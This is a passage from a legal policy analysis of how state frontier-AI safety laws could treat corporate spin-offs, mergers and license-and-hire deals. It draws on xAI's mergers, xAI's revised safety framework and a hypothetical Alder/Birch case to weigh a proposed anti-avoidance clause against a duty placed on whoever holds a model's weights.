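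The model clause would not cover either deal. When xAI bought X, no state had yet enacted a frontier AI law. California's law was in force by the time of the SpaceX merger, but that merger did not reduce anyone's duties, and xAI went on developing Grok. SpaceX treats both mergers as deals between companies under common control. If a court took the same view, SpaceX's revenue already counted toward xAI's before they merged. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors California's and New York's AI laws were a regulatory risk for xAI, so SpaceX evidently expected those laws to keep applying.

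A carelessly drafted rule could still have covered the merger. A presumption triggered by any two linked deals within two years would have applied, because these were ten months apart. A clause aimed at structures that "limit liability" might also have applied, because the people Reuters spoke to cited limiting liability as a benefit. But keeping xAI's debts and lawsuits inside xAI is the ordinary use of a subsidiary, and it does not change xAI's own duties. The model clause therefore refers to safety obligations, not to liability in general.

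SpaceX could later spin xAI off. According to the prospectus, Musk will hold more than half of SpaceX's votes after the offering. If he kept that majority, a spin-off that gave him the same share of xAI's votes would leave the companies as affiliates, and the existing laws would be enough.

### What happened to xAI's safety framework

xAI (2025) published a framework dated December 30, two days before California's law took effect. xAI (2026) replaced it with one effective June 30, almost five months after the SpaceX merger.

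| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Says that the framework complies with it | Does not mention it |
| Restricted questions about biology and chemistry | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Lying under pressure, on a public honesty test called MASK | Must be below 1 in 2 | No figure |
| Cyberattacks | Relies on the model's basic refusal of criminal requests | A core risk, with its own tests, filters and monitoring |
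| Releasing a model | xAI balances various factors, and benefits may outweigh a measured risk | Only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |

The new framework covers more risks and sets a firmer condition for release, but outsiders can no longer check that condition against a number. The old numerical thresholds were lenient, though, since a model could have lied in 49 percent of the honesty tests and passed.

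Nothing suggests that the merger caused these changes. The new framework takes much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of the leading companies, found that five of them, including xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

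The episode does show that a developer can weaken its framework without moving any employees, which no rule about reorganizations can prevent. From 2027, New York will require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but the change itself will remain lawful.

### A license and a hiring spree

The model clause would not apply to Nvidia's license-and-hire deal with Groq, although the deal has the kind of structure that worries merger authorities. Groq was known for its chips, not for training its own models, so the deal did not affect any frontier developer's safety obligations or safety framework. Even if the Justice Department concluded that Nvidia had avoided merger review, that would not be evidence of an attempt to avoid AI safety laws.

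The same structure would matter if the smaller company had built a frontier model. Suppose that in March 2030, instead of merging with Birch, Alder takes a nonexclusive license to its model and hires its researchers. Alder could argue that its framework has to cover only its own models and that Birch still owns this one. For this reason, paragraph 3 treats the license and the hiring together as a reunion. If the definition covered only mergers or share ownership, Alder could keep the scheme and change only the last step.

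### Acting before a release

The most damaging objection to borrowing a tax doctrine for AI safety is that a court can recompute a tax bill years later but may be unable to recall a model. The force of this objection depends partly on how the company releases the model. If customers use it through the company's own computers, a judge can order the company to suspend access until it has published its risk assessments. If the company has let the public download the weights, copies will remain in circulation whatever the judge orders.

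Paragraph 4 is meant to make the dispute happen earlier. Birch planned to release its model on October 1, 2029, so it would have had to give notice by August 2. The notice covers the company's history and ownership, not the results of its safety tests, so Birch could send it while it was still training the model. The waiting period need not delay the release.

A waiting period is useful only if someone can stop the release when it ends. New York's section on violations lets the attorney general seek civil penalties but does not mention injunctions. It preserves remedies under other laws, and the attorney general might find one that fits. Still, a new rule should expressly grant the power to stop a release, as paragraph 6 does.

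The judge would also need grounds for an order. In August 2029 the companies have not reunited and no presumption applies, so under the purpose rule the attorney general would have to find the memo within 60 days. Under the carry-over rule, the judge would only need to determine whether Alder transferred its AI unit within the past three years and how much revenue it had in 2027, and could do so in an afternoon. Notice and injunctions therefore work much better with the carry-over rule than with the purpose rule.

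### Fair notice and proof of purpose

Companies can fairly object that they won't know in advance what a judge will call "a principal purpose". In a 2015 opinion that Grossberg quotes, the Tax Court weighed that loss of certainty against the "fiendish complexity" of written tax rules, which allows results that their drafters plainly never contemplated.

AI safety laws are much shorter than the tax code, so complexity is a weaker reason to adopt a vague standard. A legislature can often fix a gap in a definition once it notices the gap, but it cannot fix gaps that nobody has noticed. The definitions in the three state laws have several gaps that took some work to find.

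One way to reduce the unfairness is to separate the duty from the penalty. The regulator would first tell the new company that it counts as large, and fines would start only if the company then failed to comply, so no company would be fined for guessing wrong. But a company acting in bad faith could release its model first and wait to be told, so the protection should apply only to companies that gave notice on time.

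The other difficulty is proof, since a well-advised board will be more careful than Santa Fe's managers about what it writes down. The presumption helps because a company that relies on secrecy has no evidence to rebut it. A court can also look at conduct that is harder to stage, such as whether Birch's researchers had a right to return to their old jobs, whether Alder kept first refusal over any sale of Birch, and whether Birch ever tried to raise money from anyone else. None of this is conclusive, and a patient planner could prepare for each question, but acting like an independent company for two years is expensive and starts to make the company independent in fact.

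### The cost to ordinary deals

An uncertain rule may discourage separations that have nothing to do with safety. The size of this effect depends on the consequences for a company that the rule covers by mistake. When section 355(e) applied to the grocery chain that spun off its bakery, the chain owed $84 million. A company wrongly covered by the model clause has to write a safety framework, publish its risk assessments and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. These requirements burden a new company, but they are unlikely to decide whether a multibillion-dollar separation goes ahead.

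A delayed release would cost more. At the pace of its first three months, Birch would lose about $65 million in sales for every 30 days of delay. A delay should therefore require a judge's order, and the order should end as soon as the company has done what the law requires.

Combining companies can also be unfair to a company that did nothing wrong. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by X. SpaceX points out that it did not own X at the time and that only Musk connected the two. The model clause makes each company count the other's revenue and lets a judge order either to perform a duty, but it does not let a regulator seize one company's property to pay the other's fines. A stricter version could add joint liability for companies that acted together on purpose. Without joint liability,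 a new company with no money left could ignore the fines.

### Promises that bind nobody

A rule that combines steps can only preserve a duty that already exists. If Alder had merely promised on its website to test every model for biological risks, that promise would still be unenforceable even if a court treated Alder and Birch as one company.

The state laws partly solve this, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. A legislature could extend this by binding the recipient to the transferor's framework until the recipient publishes its own. Birch would then have had rules to follow from its first day as a large developer. But the strength of this duty would depend on the framework's wording. A judge could much more easily decide whether a model answered more than 1 in 20 restricted questions than whether a company was wrong to find a risk "acceptable".

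### Binding whoever holds the model

A simpler law could require anyone who controls the weights of a frontier model, or offers the model to others, to meet every duty that a large frontier developer would owe for it, regardless of how they acquired the model. Nobody would have to prove the purpose of a deal or measure the time between two deals.

| Sequence | Model clause | Duty on the holder |
|---|---|---|
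| Alder spins off Birch, which releases a new model | Heavier duties apply only with proof or a presumption of purpose | They apply before the release |
| Birch sells its weights to Cedar, which has never trained a model | Cedar owes nothing | Cedar owes the duties |
| Alder and Birch each do part of one training run | Heavier duties apply only with proof or a presumption of purpose | They apply to whoever holds the finished model |
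| The law exempts small holders, and Alder divides its model's customers among several small companies | Heavier duties apply only with proof or a presumption of purpose | None of the small companies owes anything |

The duty on the holder works better in the first three sequences, and the model clause does not cover the second at all. The duty is weak in the last sequence. Without an exemption, it would bind every university laboratory that downloads a frontier model and every hospital that adapts one. A legislature would almost certainly exempt small holders, by revenue or number of users, and any such threshold gives companies a reason to split. A rule that combines steps could then count the small companies together.

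Some duties also aren't tied to a particular model. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the developer as an organization, perhaps once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. Its examples include protecting secret algorithms and watching for insiders who might sabotage critical safety systems, both of which a company may need to do long before it has a finished model. A spending test would have covered Birch in 2029 however little it earned, much as New York's first bill would have done. But two companies can divide a budget as easily as a training run, so this test would also need a rule for adding their spending together.

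Cedar can report what its customers do with Birch's model, but it may also not know what data the model was trained on or which dangerous abilities appeared during training. If only the current holder has duties, the company that knows the most can sell the model and stop answering questions. New York's law leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, and a chain of sales would give each company someone else to blame. A legislature could, without combining any steps, require the seller to hand over its test results with the weights and to keep reporting any dangers it learns of later.
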